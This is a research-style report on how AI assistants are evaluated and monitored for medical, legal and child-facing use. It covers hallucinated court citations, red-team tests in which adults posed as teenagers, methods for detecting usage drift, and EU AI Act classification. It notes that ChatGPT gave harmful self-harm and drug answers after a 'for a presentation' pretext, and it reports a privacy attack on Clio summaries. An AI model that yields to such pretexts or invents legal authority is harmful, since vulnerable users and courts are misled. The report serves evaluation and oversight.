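The exam problem also arose in law several years ago. Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could pass the US bar exam. But when Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked models specific questions about real federal court cases, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time. The models also tended to accept mistaken legal assumptions in the questions. This is especially dangerous for people without a lawyer, who may not know that their assumptions are wrong.

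Giving a model access to a legal database reduces its errors but does not eliminate them. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools sold specifically to lawyers. The better tools gave false or unsupported answers about 17% of the time and the worst about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 alone.

Later systems did better. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared ChatGPT and three legal research products with lawyers on about 200 US research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. But lawyers and law firms helped prepare the questions. A tenant with an eviction notice may not know which date matters or which court is involved, so the test is weak evidence that ChatGPT would give that tenant safe advice.

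The clearest record of harm comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on invented material from AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases, and he was adding several a day. Even at two a day, the total would have passed 1,200 by December 2026.

False legal citations can start with a member of the public, as in the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. The claimant used AI tools and online sources for legal research, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

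Charlotin's database counts mistakes but can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. It includes only mistakes that a judge or opponent noticed and a court wrote about. It also captures one unusually visible kind of mistake, citing cases that don't exist, which anyone with access to a legal database can check. Bad advice to accept a low settlement or miss a hearing may never come to a court's attention.

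### When researchers pose as children

In tests of child-facing use, adults usually pretend to be teenagers. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT sometimes refused at first, then answered when a researcher said the information was for a presentation. The group also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's programming interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

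The 53% figure is limited as evidence about children because the programming interface had no account that identified the user as 13, so this part of the test measured how the model responds to any user. The researchers had also chosen prompts on dangerous subjects, so 53% is not the share of children's conversations that go wrong. The conversations from the children's accounts are better evidence on child-facing use, but there were few of them.

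Brewster and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenagers who disclosed suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of cases, compared with 22% for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or role-play. Firms often build companion products on general-purpose models, so a regulator can learn little from a general assistant's good result about a companion that another firm has built on a similar model.

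Long conversations can reveal failures that don't appear in short ones. In 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Stanford's Brainstorm lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The assistants responded fairly well when a single message stated the problem explicitly. They did much worse in long conversations where testers posing as teenagers gave scattered hints of an eating disorder, psychosis or another condition. Adults can drop hints too, but teenagers may be less able to name what is wrong and less likely to have someone else notice.

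Adult researchers know what they are testing for, and may write more knowingly than a real 13-year-old or push harder for a bad answer. Ethical rules rightly prevent researchers from exposing real children to potentially dangerous advice, so there is no equivalent of the Oxford experiment with children. Existing tests measure only what assistants say to children and don't track what children do afterwards.

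### What better models can fix

For a user to end up with good advice, they have to supply the important facts, the model has to interpret them correctly, and the user has to understand and act on the answer. A simple model multiplies the chances of each:

*chance of a good outcome = chance the facts arrive × chance the model is right × chance the user acts correctly*

Suppose, with invented figures, that these chances are 70%, 95% and 70%. Multiplied together, they give about 47%. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% increases the result only to 49%. If the assistant instead asks good questions and gets the necessary facts 90% of the time, the result is 60%, even with the original accuracy. The steps are not fully independent, but the example shows why a higher exam score may barely change what happens to patients.

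Newer models make fewer errors in the middle step. The six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency every time when given the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health had missed it in five of 32 responses. OpenAI's figures suggest that factual errors have fallen too.

The other two steps depend on the user as well as the model. An assistant can ask about a symptom and make a frightened person more likely to answer accurately or go to hospital, but it cannot guarantee either. OpenAI's reviewers found that GPT-5.5 Instant sought missing context more reliably than older models. Repeating the Oxford experiment with current assistants would show how much this has narrowed the gap, which another exam benchmark would not measure.

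### Safer than what?

Many people who ask an assistant for advice have no doctor or lawyer available. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In parts of northern Nigeria, the alternative to a model may be no clinician at all. A regulator that judges an assistant against a perfect expert could end up removing the only help these people have.

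This objection is largely right about what to measure, but studies that compare assistants with realistic alternatives do not all favour assistants. Bean and colleagues let their control group use whatever they normally would, and the models did not beat it. The Penda study compared clinicians who had the assistant with clinicians who did not, and the model helped. OpenAI's comparison was less realistic because its doctors had unlimited time to write their answers. Beating them is impressive, but few people could get such an answer from a doctor late at night.

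The right comparison also differs from person to person. Advice that is right most of the time may help someone with no access to care, but harm someone who would have gone to a doctor and is persuaded to stay at home. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first person gains one unit of benefit and the second loses four. The assistant then does more good than harm only if fewer than 20% of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor. None of the surveys of health use measures that share. KFF's poll shows how many people saw a professional after asking AI, but not how many would have seen one without asking.

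It is even harder to know what a child would have done without an assistant. A teenager who confides in an assistant might otherwise have told a parent, searched a forum that encourages self-harm, or told nobody. An assistant that responds well could be far better than the forum or telling nobody, and still do harm if it regularly replaces talking to a parent.

A fair comparison with the help users would otherwise have can justify allowing an imperfect assistant, but it does not make every error acceptable. For example, some users' lack of a therapist does not excuse a crisis banner that disappears when they mention a normal blood test, if the provider could easily display it reliably.

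## How can a provider or regulator detect that use has drifted?

A provider can detect drift by using software to sort a sample of its conversations by use, then comparing the mix with the one it assumed when it assessed the system. The result depends on how accurately the software sorts, which is hard to check without reading some of the conversations. A regulator usually has no conversations to sort, so it has to rely on what providers publish and on indirect evidence such as surveys, complaints and customer reviews.

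### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), now called Anthropic Insights. For each conversation in a sample, a model answers set questions, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. Software then clusters conversations whose answers have similar meanings. A second model call gives each cluster a title and short description, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts see the clusters but not the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

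In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio may group rare topics and mixed conversations badly. Clio's main strength for detecting drift is that nobody has to list the possible uses beforehand. If many parents began asking Claude to interpret their children's school assessments, those conversations could appear as a cluster even if no one at Anthropic had anticipated that use. Clio's map of the clusters can also show which ones are growing.

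Clusters are less suited to measuring a trend. Clio forms them afresh from each sample, so a cluster about medication in March may not cover the same conversations as one with a similar title in September. A provider has to ask the same question every time, which the tool allows by tallying answers to multiple-choice questions, as Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains. A sensible routine would probably use open-ended clusters to discover a new use and a fixed question to count it each month.

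If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude gives one even when nothing in the conversation supports it. "What medical risk does this conversation pose?" could therefore turn up medical risks in requests for soup recipes, so Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option. It also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because Clio's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm.

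OpenAI's Signals, the public statistics on ChatGPT use, is based on a sample of 100,000 messages a month. According to OpenAI's guide to the data, a language model reads the last message in a conversation, with the earlier messages as context, and gives it one of 24 fixed labels. None of these labels is for legal use. OpenAI then merges the labels into seven broad topics for publication. The published data don't show "health, fitness, beauty or self-care" separately, because that label is merged into "practical guidance" along with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas.

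OpenAI should therefore already have a monthly health series going back to July 2024, and could publish it without reclassifying any messages. The series would measure medical use imperfectly, because the examples that define the health label include eyebrow care and cardio fitness but no symptoms. Many labels also describe the task, whatever its subject, so a request to translate a hospital letter would probably count as translation rather than health.

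Signals has a second set of labels that may be more useful. OpenAI also sorts US messages into 332 work activities, including "diagnose health conditions or disorders" and "research laws, precedents, or other legal data". It publishes downloadable monthly shares for these activities, but pools the rare ones into one group. An outsider could at least check whether any medical or legal activity is common enough to be listed separately, and whether its share is rising.

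### Comparing the mix with the one at assessment

A provider needs a baseline to measure drift. A new product has no traffic before launch, so the baseline has to come from the test questions, an older product or the first weeks of use. Using the first weeks is convenient but can be misleading. The assistant in the opening example was failing the medical threshold from the beginning, so that baseline would treat its medical use as normal. If the test questions included no medical ones, comparing traffic with them would make the gap obvious from the first day.

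A common measure of how much the mix of uses has changed adds up the changes in each use's share, counting falls as positive, and halves the total. If medical conversations rise from 1% to 6% and general ones fall from 99% to 94%, the difference is 5 percentage points. It would also be 5 points if 5% of conversations had shifted from recipes to holidays. For safety, it therefore makes more sense to track a few high-stakes uses separately than to rely on one overall figure.

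With this much data, even trivial changes are statistically significant. In a sample of 100,000 messages, chance will move a share of about 3% by only about 0.1 percentage points either way. A significance test therefore cannot determine how large a change deserves attention, so someone has to choose a threshold, such as a doubling of the medical share.

A change in the mix also does not prove that the answers have got worse. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared real user prompts across periods, user groups and regions in 192 settings. Performance fell particularly when the users came from other groups or regions, and the losses over time were correlated with how far the prompts had shifted. They trained 81 models, so the losses may be different for the much larger models behind commercial assistants. The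 correlation is still a good reason to run new tests after a large shift.

### What classifier errors do to the result

Software that labels conversations makes mistakes, which can hide most of the relative change in use. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of medical conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the others (its false-positive rate). If the true medical share triples from 1% to 3%, the share flagged as medical rises only from about 2.9% to 4.6%, an increase of roughly 60% rather than 200%.

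| Share of all conversations | True medical share 1% | True medical share 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, correctly flagged | 0.90% | 2.70% |
| Not medical, wrongly flagged | 1.98% | 1.94% |
| Total flagged | 2.88% | 4.64% |

The flagged share rises by only about 60%, from roughly 2.9% to 4.6%. Almost all conversations are non-medical, so even with a 2% error rate among them, fewer than a third of the flagged conversations in the first column are really medical.

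If the provider knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

*flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)*

*true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

For the second column, this gives (4.64 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 3%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as classifiers. The provider estimates the two error rates from a sample of conversations that people have labelled.

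Small errors in those rates change the estimate a lot when the use is uncommon. Suppose 2.88% of conversations are flagged and the true false-positive rate is 2%, which gives a medical share of 1%. If the provider believes the false-positive rate is 2.5%, the formula gives 0.4%, and if it believes the rate is 1.5%, the formula gives 1.6%. The higher estimate is more than three times the lower one, so this uncertainty is as large as the drift in the example. Labelling 3,000 non-medical conversations by hand would still leave a margin of about half a percentage point either way in the false-positive rate.

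The size of the rise is much easier to measure than the starting level. Dividing the 1.76-point rise in the flagged share by 0.88 gives a 2-point rise in the true share, and using either of the mistaken false-positive rates still gives almost exactly 2 points. A provider could therefore be confident that the medical share of conversations had risen by about 2 points without knowing whether it started at 0.4% or 1.6%.

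This correction only works if the classifier's error rates stay the same, and drift can change them. New users may describe symptoms in slang, or in a language the classifier handles badly. If the classifier catches 90% of the original medical conversations but only 60% of the new ones, the formula gives a medical share of 2.3% when the true share is 3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to comparisons of peer reviews, lists constant error rates as an assumption. A provider that suspects it has a new group of users should label some of their conversations by hand before relying on the old rates.

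The formula can also give a negative estimate, when the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), a study of the same formula in antibody testing, found that this replacement biases estimates upwards when the true share is 5% or less and the false-positive rate is 5% or more. Medical questions about symptoms and the care of a condition make up perhaps 2–4% of use, so their true share is low enough to meet the first condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate.

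A classifier is least informative when it flags nothing, because no correction can recover the true number of cases from zero flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. A provider whose classifier flags no medical conversations should therefore have people check a random sample before concluding that there are none.

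### Raising an alarm when small changes add up

Drift is often gradual, so a provider that compares each week only with the week before may never see a change large enough to investigate. Setting the threshold low enough to catch such small changes will cause constant false alarms from ordinary variation.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control that deals with this by keeping a running total:

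*new total = previous total + this week's share − baseline − allowance*

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The allowance absorbs ordinary variation, and the provider investigates when the total passes a limit. In this invented example, the baseline is 2.9%, the allowance is 0.1 points and the limit is 0.5 points.

| Week | Flagged share | Share minus baseline and allowance | Running total |
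|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The alarm goes off in week 6, although the flagged share never changes by more than 0.1 percentage points from one week to the next. At the earlier error rates, a flagged share of 3.2% means that about 1.4% of conversations are medical, up from 1%. An alarm set to go off only when a single week exceeded 3.5% would not yet have gone off.

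Setting the limit lower catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built a tool, AIM-CU, that helps with this trade-off. According to SPIE, the optics society that hosted a talk on it, the user enters an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the tool calculates suitable settings and the expected delay in detection. AIM-CU monitors the performance of medical AI, but the same calculation would work for monitoring a use's share of the total. School terms and flu seasons also change what people ask, so a provider would need to adjust the baseline for them or accept some alarms every autumn.

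The same kind of test can track errors as well as topics. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes scoring each interaction on a property such as reliability or safety and raising an alarm when the scores depart from their normal pattern. An alarm could lead the provider to start a human review or suspend a feature. Xie adds that the provider may also have to recalibrate, because the conditions behind the old calibration no longer hold.

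Measuring a model's error rate usually requires people to judge its answers, which is slow. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a language model. In one experiment, the researchers began adding harder questions at step 200, and the error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The new method detected this at about step 500 and the comparison method at about step 530, so both let the model operate above the limit for more than 200 steps. Monitoring the mix of questions could give an earlier warning, because the mix began to change 80 steps before the error rate crossed the limit.

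Regulators have not settled on how to detect drift or how much of it should raise an alarm. The FDA has asked for comments on how to detect changes in the inputs and outputs of AI devices, but said its request did not signal proposed or final expectations, according to the law firm Covington. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report from the US standards agency based on three workshops and a literature review, records repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods.

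### Signals from outside the traffic

A regulator without access to conversations can look for the effects of drift. Reports of harm are the most direct evidence, and they can reveal rare events that a sample would miss. But they do not show how common a use is, and someone has to connect the harm to the assistant before reporting it. The FDA's reporting system covers medical devices, so it would not routinely collect reports about a general assistant that its provider does not sell as one. Even for AI devices, the American Hospital Association has urged the FDA to update the system because of AI-specific problems such as hallucinations, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

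Surveys also reach people who use assistants through an employer or another company's app, but they are slow and can miss small changes. With about 2,500 respondents and a result near 30%, the margin of error is nearly 2 percentage points either way, so comparing two such polls can reliably detect only a change of about 2.5 points or more. That was enough to show the rise in monthly health use in KFF's polls, but not to track something that 1% of adults do.

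Evidence from app stores is easier to collect. A listing shows the name, category, age rating and description a company has chosen for its product, and a regulator can save copies and compare them over time. If an app moves from the "productivity" category to "health", or its new screenshots show questions about symptoms, its maker has noticed the new use and is probably encouraging it. Customer reviews may reveal the new use earlier, because users often mention what they used a product for.

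The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explored several of these signals through its AI Airlock, a programme for testing how to regulate medical AI. In February 2026 it brought together manufacturers, clinicians, regulators, patient representatives and others to discuss two products. The first, TORTUS, listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its maker has registered it in the lowest class of medical device. The second, Nu, is a health coach that Numan presents as a wellness tool. Numan wants it to explain users' blood test results.

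MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants were significantly concerned about off-label use. They suggested that manufacturers look for it in customer reviews as well as their own data. They doubted that the public would recognise when a product had gone beyond its validated purpose, and proposed that clinicians and the health system act as "smoke detectors". They also wanted a way to report out-of-scope use, perhaps similar to how security researchers report software flaws. These are the participants' views, not MHRA policy, and the workshop did not measure how often off-label use happens.

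Clinicians can give early warning of a problem only if they see the patient, and KFF's polling suggests that many people who use AI for health advice do not follow up with a professional. Clinicians will therefore tend to miss people who relied only on an assistant's answer, who are probably at greater risk if that answer is bad.

The participants also said that clinicians may stop checking TORTUS's notes as they come to trust it. A topic classifier would not detect this, because the users, the task and the conversations would all look the same even though the check that the safety case relied on had disappeared. A manufacturer could detect it by measuring how often clinicians edit the notes, or by inserting a known mistake in a training exercise and seeing who catches it.

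Participants agreed that disclaimers alone do not prevent off-label use and favoured technical limits on what a product will answer. But they recognised that these limits could drive users to general assistants without them. A drop in off-label use of a regulated product may therefore mean only that users have switched to those assistants. Participants recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. This would simplify monitoring but also remove help from people who have no realistic alternative.

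### Monitoring capabilities instead of tasks

A hospital may use the same general-purpose model for dozens of tasks, and staff can invent new ones faster than anyone can set up monitoring. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that health care organisations monitor the capabilities that tasks share, such as summarising, translating or answering questions. They reason that older medical AI learned one task from one population, so its performance was bound to decline as patients changed. A general-purpose model was not trained for a specific clinical task or population, so a hospital cannot assume that it will decline in the same way, or predict where it will go wrong.

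They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the omissions from all three tasks, it finds that they happen when the input is too long, and it can fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

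Some invented numbers show why pooling helps. Suppose three tasks each produce 10,000 summaries a month, normally with 10 omissions per task, and one month each task has 16. For a single task, chance alone would produce a result that high about one month in 20, so a manager could reasonably ignore it. Together the tasks have 48 omissions instead of 30, and chance alone would produce a total that high less than once in 500 months.

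A pooled error rate is an average, so a change in how often staff use the model for each task can move it or hide a rise in errors. To detect use drift, the hospital needs to record how many summaries come from each task as well as the overall rate.

Kellogg and colleagues expect their approach to work alongside other checks. Automated tools would screen most outputs and people would review the flagged ones, with separate monitoring for the riskiest tasks, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician checks. They acknowledge that staff may build private uses without reporting them, and that nobody has yet defined suitable alarm levels. The proposal suits a hospital, which knows its tasks and can log them. It would be harder to apply for the provider of a public assistant, which would first have to infer the task from each conversation.

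### What each method misses

Open-weight models are the largest gap in traffic monitoring. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, and the developer never sees the conversations. The small offline models that performed badly on health questions in Hausa can be used this way, so their developers could not detect a rise in medical questions from northern Nigeria.

Business use is only partly visible. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Anthropic's business customers from their published results, and even Clio's safety investigations leave out some organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. Signals has a similar gap. If a hospital or school moved its staff from personal to business accounts, their use would disappear from these statistics, and the published share could fall for that reason alone.

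Apps built by other firms cause a similar problem. The firm behind a companion app for teenagers can see its users' conversations, but the developer of the underlying model may see only requests from a business customer, or nothing at all if the firm runs an open-weight model. The firm is in the best position to detect drift, but may have less money and expertise than the developer.

Rare but severe uses are hard to find even in complete data. If a use doubles from one conversation in 10,000 to two, a classifier with the error rates from the earlier example would flag 2.018% of conversations instead of 2.009%. Even in a sample of a million conversations, chance variation is about three times as large as that change. Clio may not show the use, because it drops clusters below a minimum size to protect privacy. Researchers have given 50 as an example of that minimum, and a sample of 250,000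 conversations would contain only about 25 examples of a use that occurs once in 10,000. Detectors that act within a single conversation can still catch such cases, because they do not need a pattern across many users.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clio and Signals | Changes in the mix of uses on a provider's own consumer product | Open-weight models, most business and downstream use, rare uses |
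| Surveys | Broad changes across all providers | Small changes, rare uses, anything people forget or hide |
| Incident reports | Serious harm, including from rare uses | How common a use is, and harm nobody links to AI |
| App-store listings and reviews | Changes in how companies and users describe a product | Uses that nobody mentions in public |
| Researchers' audits | How a model answers a given question | Whether real users ask that question |

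### The privacy objection

To find out that more people are asking about cancer, a provider has to work out which conversations are about cancer. People may object even if no employee reads their conversations, because they told an assistant about an illness to get advice, not to contribute to statistics. The same systems could also be used for other purposes. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees cannot see raw conversations when they use Clio for research on aggregate patterns. But when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off some privacy protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

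Aggregation mainly addresses the narrower concern that published results will expose someone. Clio prompts the model to omit private details at two stages, drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model check the final descriptions. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the resulting clusters. For its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. The team identified none, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

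These checks do not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed in a laboratory test on synthetic medical chats that summaries from a local copy of Clio could reveal a person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring further protections, but considers such an attack on its published research data too difficult to be a serious threat. Annamalai and colleagues disagree, and argue that only formal privacy guarantees, such as those Urania offers, will be enough.

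OpenAI protects the Signals statistics with a formal guarantee, differential privacy. It adds random noise to the counts to limit how much any one message can affect the published results. With OpenAI's setting, adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny chance of a larger change. The guarantee applies to each message separately, so someone who sends 200 messages about the same illness has weaker protection than someone who sends one. Adding noise to counts is also much easier than adding it to Clio's written descriptions, which is why Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests instead.

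Privacy protection also makes drift harder to measure. Correcting for classifier errors requires people to read and label conversations, which these systems are designed to avoid. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, because they could compare the labels with the text there. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

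A provider could instead ask a random sample of users for permission to have trained staff read a few of their conversations. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, especially on health, so the error rates would still be uncertain. But they would probably be better than error rates from another product, and asking permission would respect people who do not want their messages read.

### What outsiders can verify

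Without a provider's data, outsiders can still measure how a model answers a set of questions and tell whether the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The method records the probabilities that a model assigns to the first piece of its answer, then tests whether they have shifted. The researchers monitored hundreds of commercial connections to models and found dozens of unexplained changes. The method does not detect drift in use, but if reports of harm rise while the model stays the same, a change in use becomes a more likely explanation.

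Outsiders cannot fully check a provider's figures for the mix of uses. They can download the Signals data but not the messages behind it, so they cannot estimate the classifier's error rates. Researchers can partly check the figures by reading and labeling donated chat histories themselves, but a one-time collection will not show later drift.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that is the closest thing so far to independent access. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and received summaries of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

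The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis and reviewed every cluster before releasing it. It altered or removed less than 5% of clusters in each study and told the researchers why. They were free to publish unwelcome findings, but they had to trust that Anthropic had drawn the sample fairly and that Claude had labelled it correctly.

The pilot was not designed to track drift in medical, legal or child-facing use. Each group studied a single period in April and May 2026. Only METR, which studied coding, chose a period that covered a model release so it could compare use before and after. Anthropic also found the programme slow and expensive to run. Repeating one fixed question about medical or legal use every few months would take much less work than three new studies and would give a regulator more information about drift.

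## When does the law count an undeclared use as an intended one?

Under the European Commission's draft reading of the AI Act, an undeclared use can count as intended if the provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not rule that use out. This depends on what the provider writes, not on what users do. US medical device law allows a wider range of evidence of intended use, including a product's design and what its maker knows about how it is used. Neither law covers ordinary legal advice to the public or everyday chat with children.

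### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's materials, such as its instructions and advertising. If a company advertises an assistant for "any task" and never mentions recruitment, those materials may not make clear whether recruitment is an intended use.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. Under paragraph 12, a regulator would also read the provider's contracts, terms of service and usage policy. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk, particularly when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

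A disclaimer for a use does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote that use. The European Commission wants any limits described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all of the provider's materials. Companies that sell the same model could therefore end up in different risk tiers if they describe its uses differently.

| Hypothetical provider | Advertising | Terms of service | Likely result for recruitment |
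|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Helps with any task" | No mention of recruitment | High-risk |
| B | Shows a manager ranking applicants | Forbid recruitment | High-risk |
| C | Shows writing and coding, and rules out recruitment | Forbid recruitment | Not high-risk |

The same number of managers might use each of the three products to rank applicants, but usage data play no part in classification. The European Commission expects a provider to classify its system before launch, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. If company C later found that 5% of its conversations were about hiring, its product's intended purpose would stay the same unless the company also changed what it told customers.

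Paragraph 12 also treats foreseeability as a reason to count a use as intended, which is unusual because reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. These positions can be reconciled, because a foreseeable use is misuse only if the provider has properly excluded it and is otherwise intended, but the classification then depends on the provider's wording.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the practical effect as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm notes that many providers explicitly advertise their products for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions. Those providers may not be able to avoid high-risk classification by excluding such uses in their terms.

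### Does this make every assistant high-risk?

When the consultation on the draft EU guidelines closed in July, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups were concerned the draft would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk.

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. It objects that paragraph 12 therefore replaces a test of what the provider intends with a test of what the product can do. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

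BSA had already asked for contracts to be given more weight. Its July reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), proposed that a system should not be high-risk if the provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and not designed for specific high-risk uses. A customer who chose such a use would be responsible instead, under Article 25, which can turn a customer into a provider.

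A member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, writing as abeldantas, argues in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that the industry argument is a straw man. Paragraph 12 applies to a system sold for everything without real limits, and a provider can avoid it by setting real limits. Companies already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs or biological weapons, so they can hardly claim to be unable to restrict a use. On this view, a provider can comply for the high-risk parts of its product, comply for the whole product, or build a version that excludes high-risk uses.

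Paragraph 12 supports this reply more than it supports BSA's reading. The Commission asks providers to describe their limits consistently, but does not ask them to prevent every breach. If a provider genuinely excluded recruitment, its system would not become high-risk just because one manager got around the restriction.

But hiring uses are harder to filter out than the comparison with weapons suggests. A job seeker who wants comments on a CV and an employer screening applicants may upload the same document. An employer can also remove the names and ask the assistant to rank "five profiles". A filter would block some job seekers if it were strict and miss some employers if it were loose. BSA therefore has good reason to ask for examples of adequate limits, because paragraph 12 contains none.

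The draft's discussion of elections includes a useful example. AI systems intended to influence how people vote are high-risk, but according to the European Commission, a general-purpose chatbot stays out of this category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly replying that it cannot give voting advice. The chatbot's behaviour therefore counts as well as the provider's documents. If the Commission applied the same approach to recruitment, a provider could point to tests showing that its assistant usually declines to rank applicants, though the draft does not say how often the assistant would have to decline.

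BSA also objects to paragraph 75, which concerns products built from several AI systems. The Commission would classify the combination as a whole if its joint output materially influences a decision in a high-risk use. BSA fears that a company could face high-risk duties because a customer built the company's harmless component into a hiring tool. Paragraph 75 treats the combined tool as one high-risk system, but it does not name the component's supplier as that system's provider. The Commission could settle much of this dispute by stating who the provider is.

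Some critics think the draft is too lenient. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, thinks several of the exclusions rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The group also wants the Commission to specify when a customer that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's duties.

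The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026, and BSA was still asking for changes to the draft in September. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says there is no formal timetable, whereas Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* says the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably use it as their starting point.

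### Which drifted uses can become high-risk?

Paragraph 12 matters only if the Act treats the undeclared use as high-risk. The European Commission describes Annex III as exhaustive, and its draft examples leave out most of what the public asks assistants to do.

| Use of a general assistant | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employer screens job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
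| A hospital sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Emergency triage is on the list |
| Someone asks whether their own symptoms are urgent | Probably not | No emergency service is involved, though device law may apply |
| A judge gets help applying the law to a case | Yes | Help for judicial authorities is on the list |
| A tenant or their lawyer drafts a claim | No | Neither acts for a court |
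| A teacher marks work that counts towards a final grade | Yes | Evaluating learning outcomes is on the list |
| A pupil chooses to get help with homework | No | The result does not decide a grade or qualification |
| A child chats about friends or worries | No | No entry covers it |

Emergency triage is the hardest of these to classify. The draft's examples include the chatbot for emergency mental health services and software that ranks calls to 112, the EU's emergency number. The Commission relies on EU telecoms law for the meaning of "emergency call", which refers to contact with a centre that receives requests for emergency help. Someone who types "my chest hurts" into ChatGPT has not contacted such a centre. The classification might be different if the assistant were connected to a crisis service and set the order in which people were put through.

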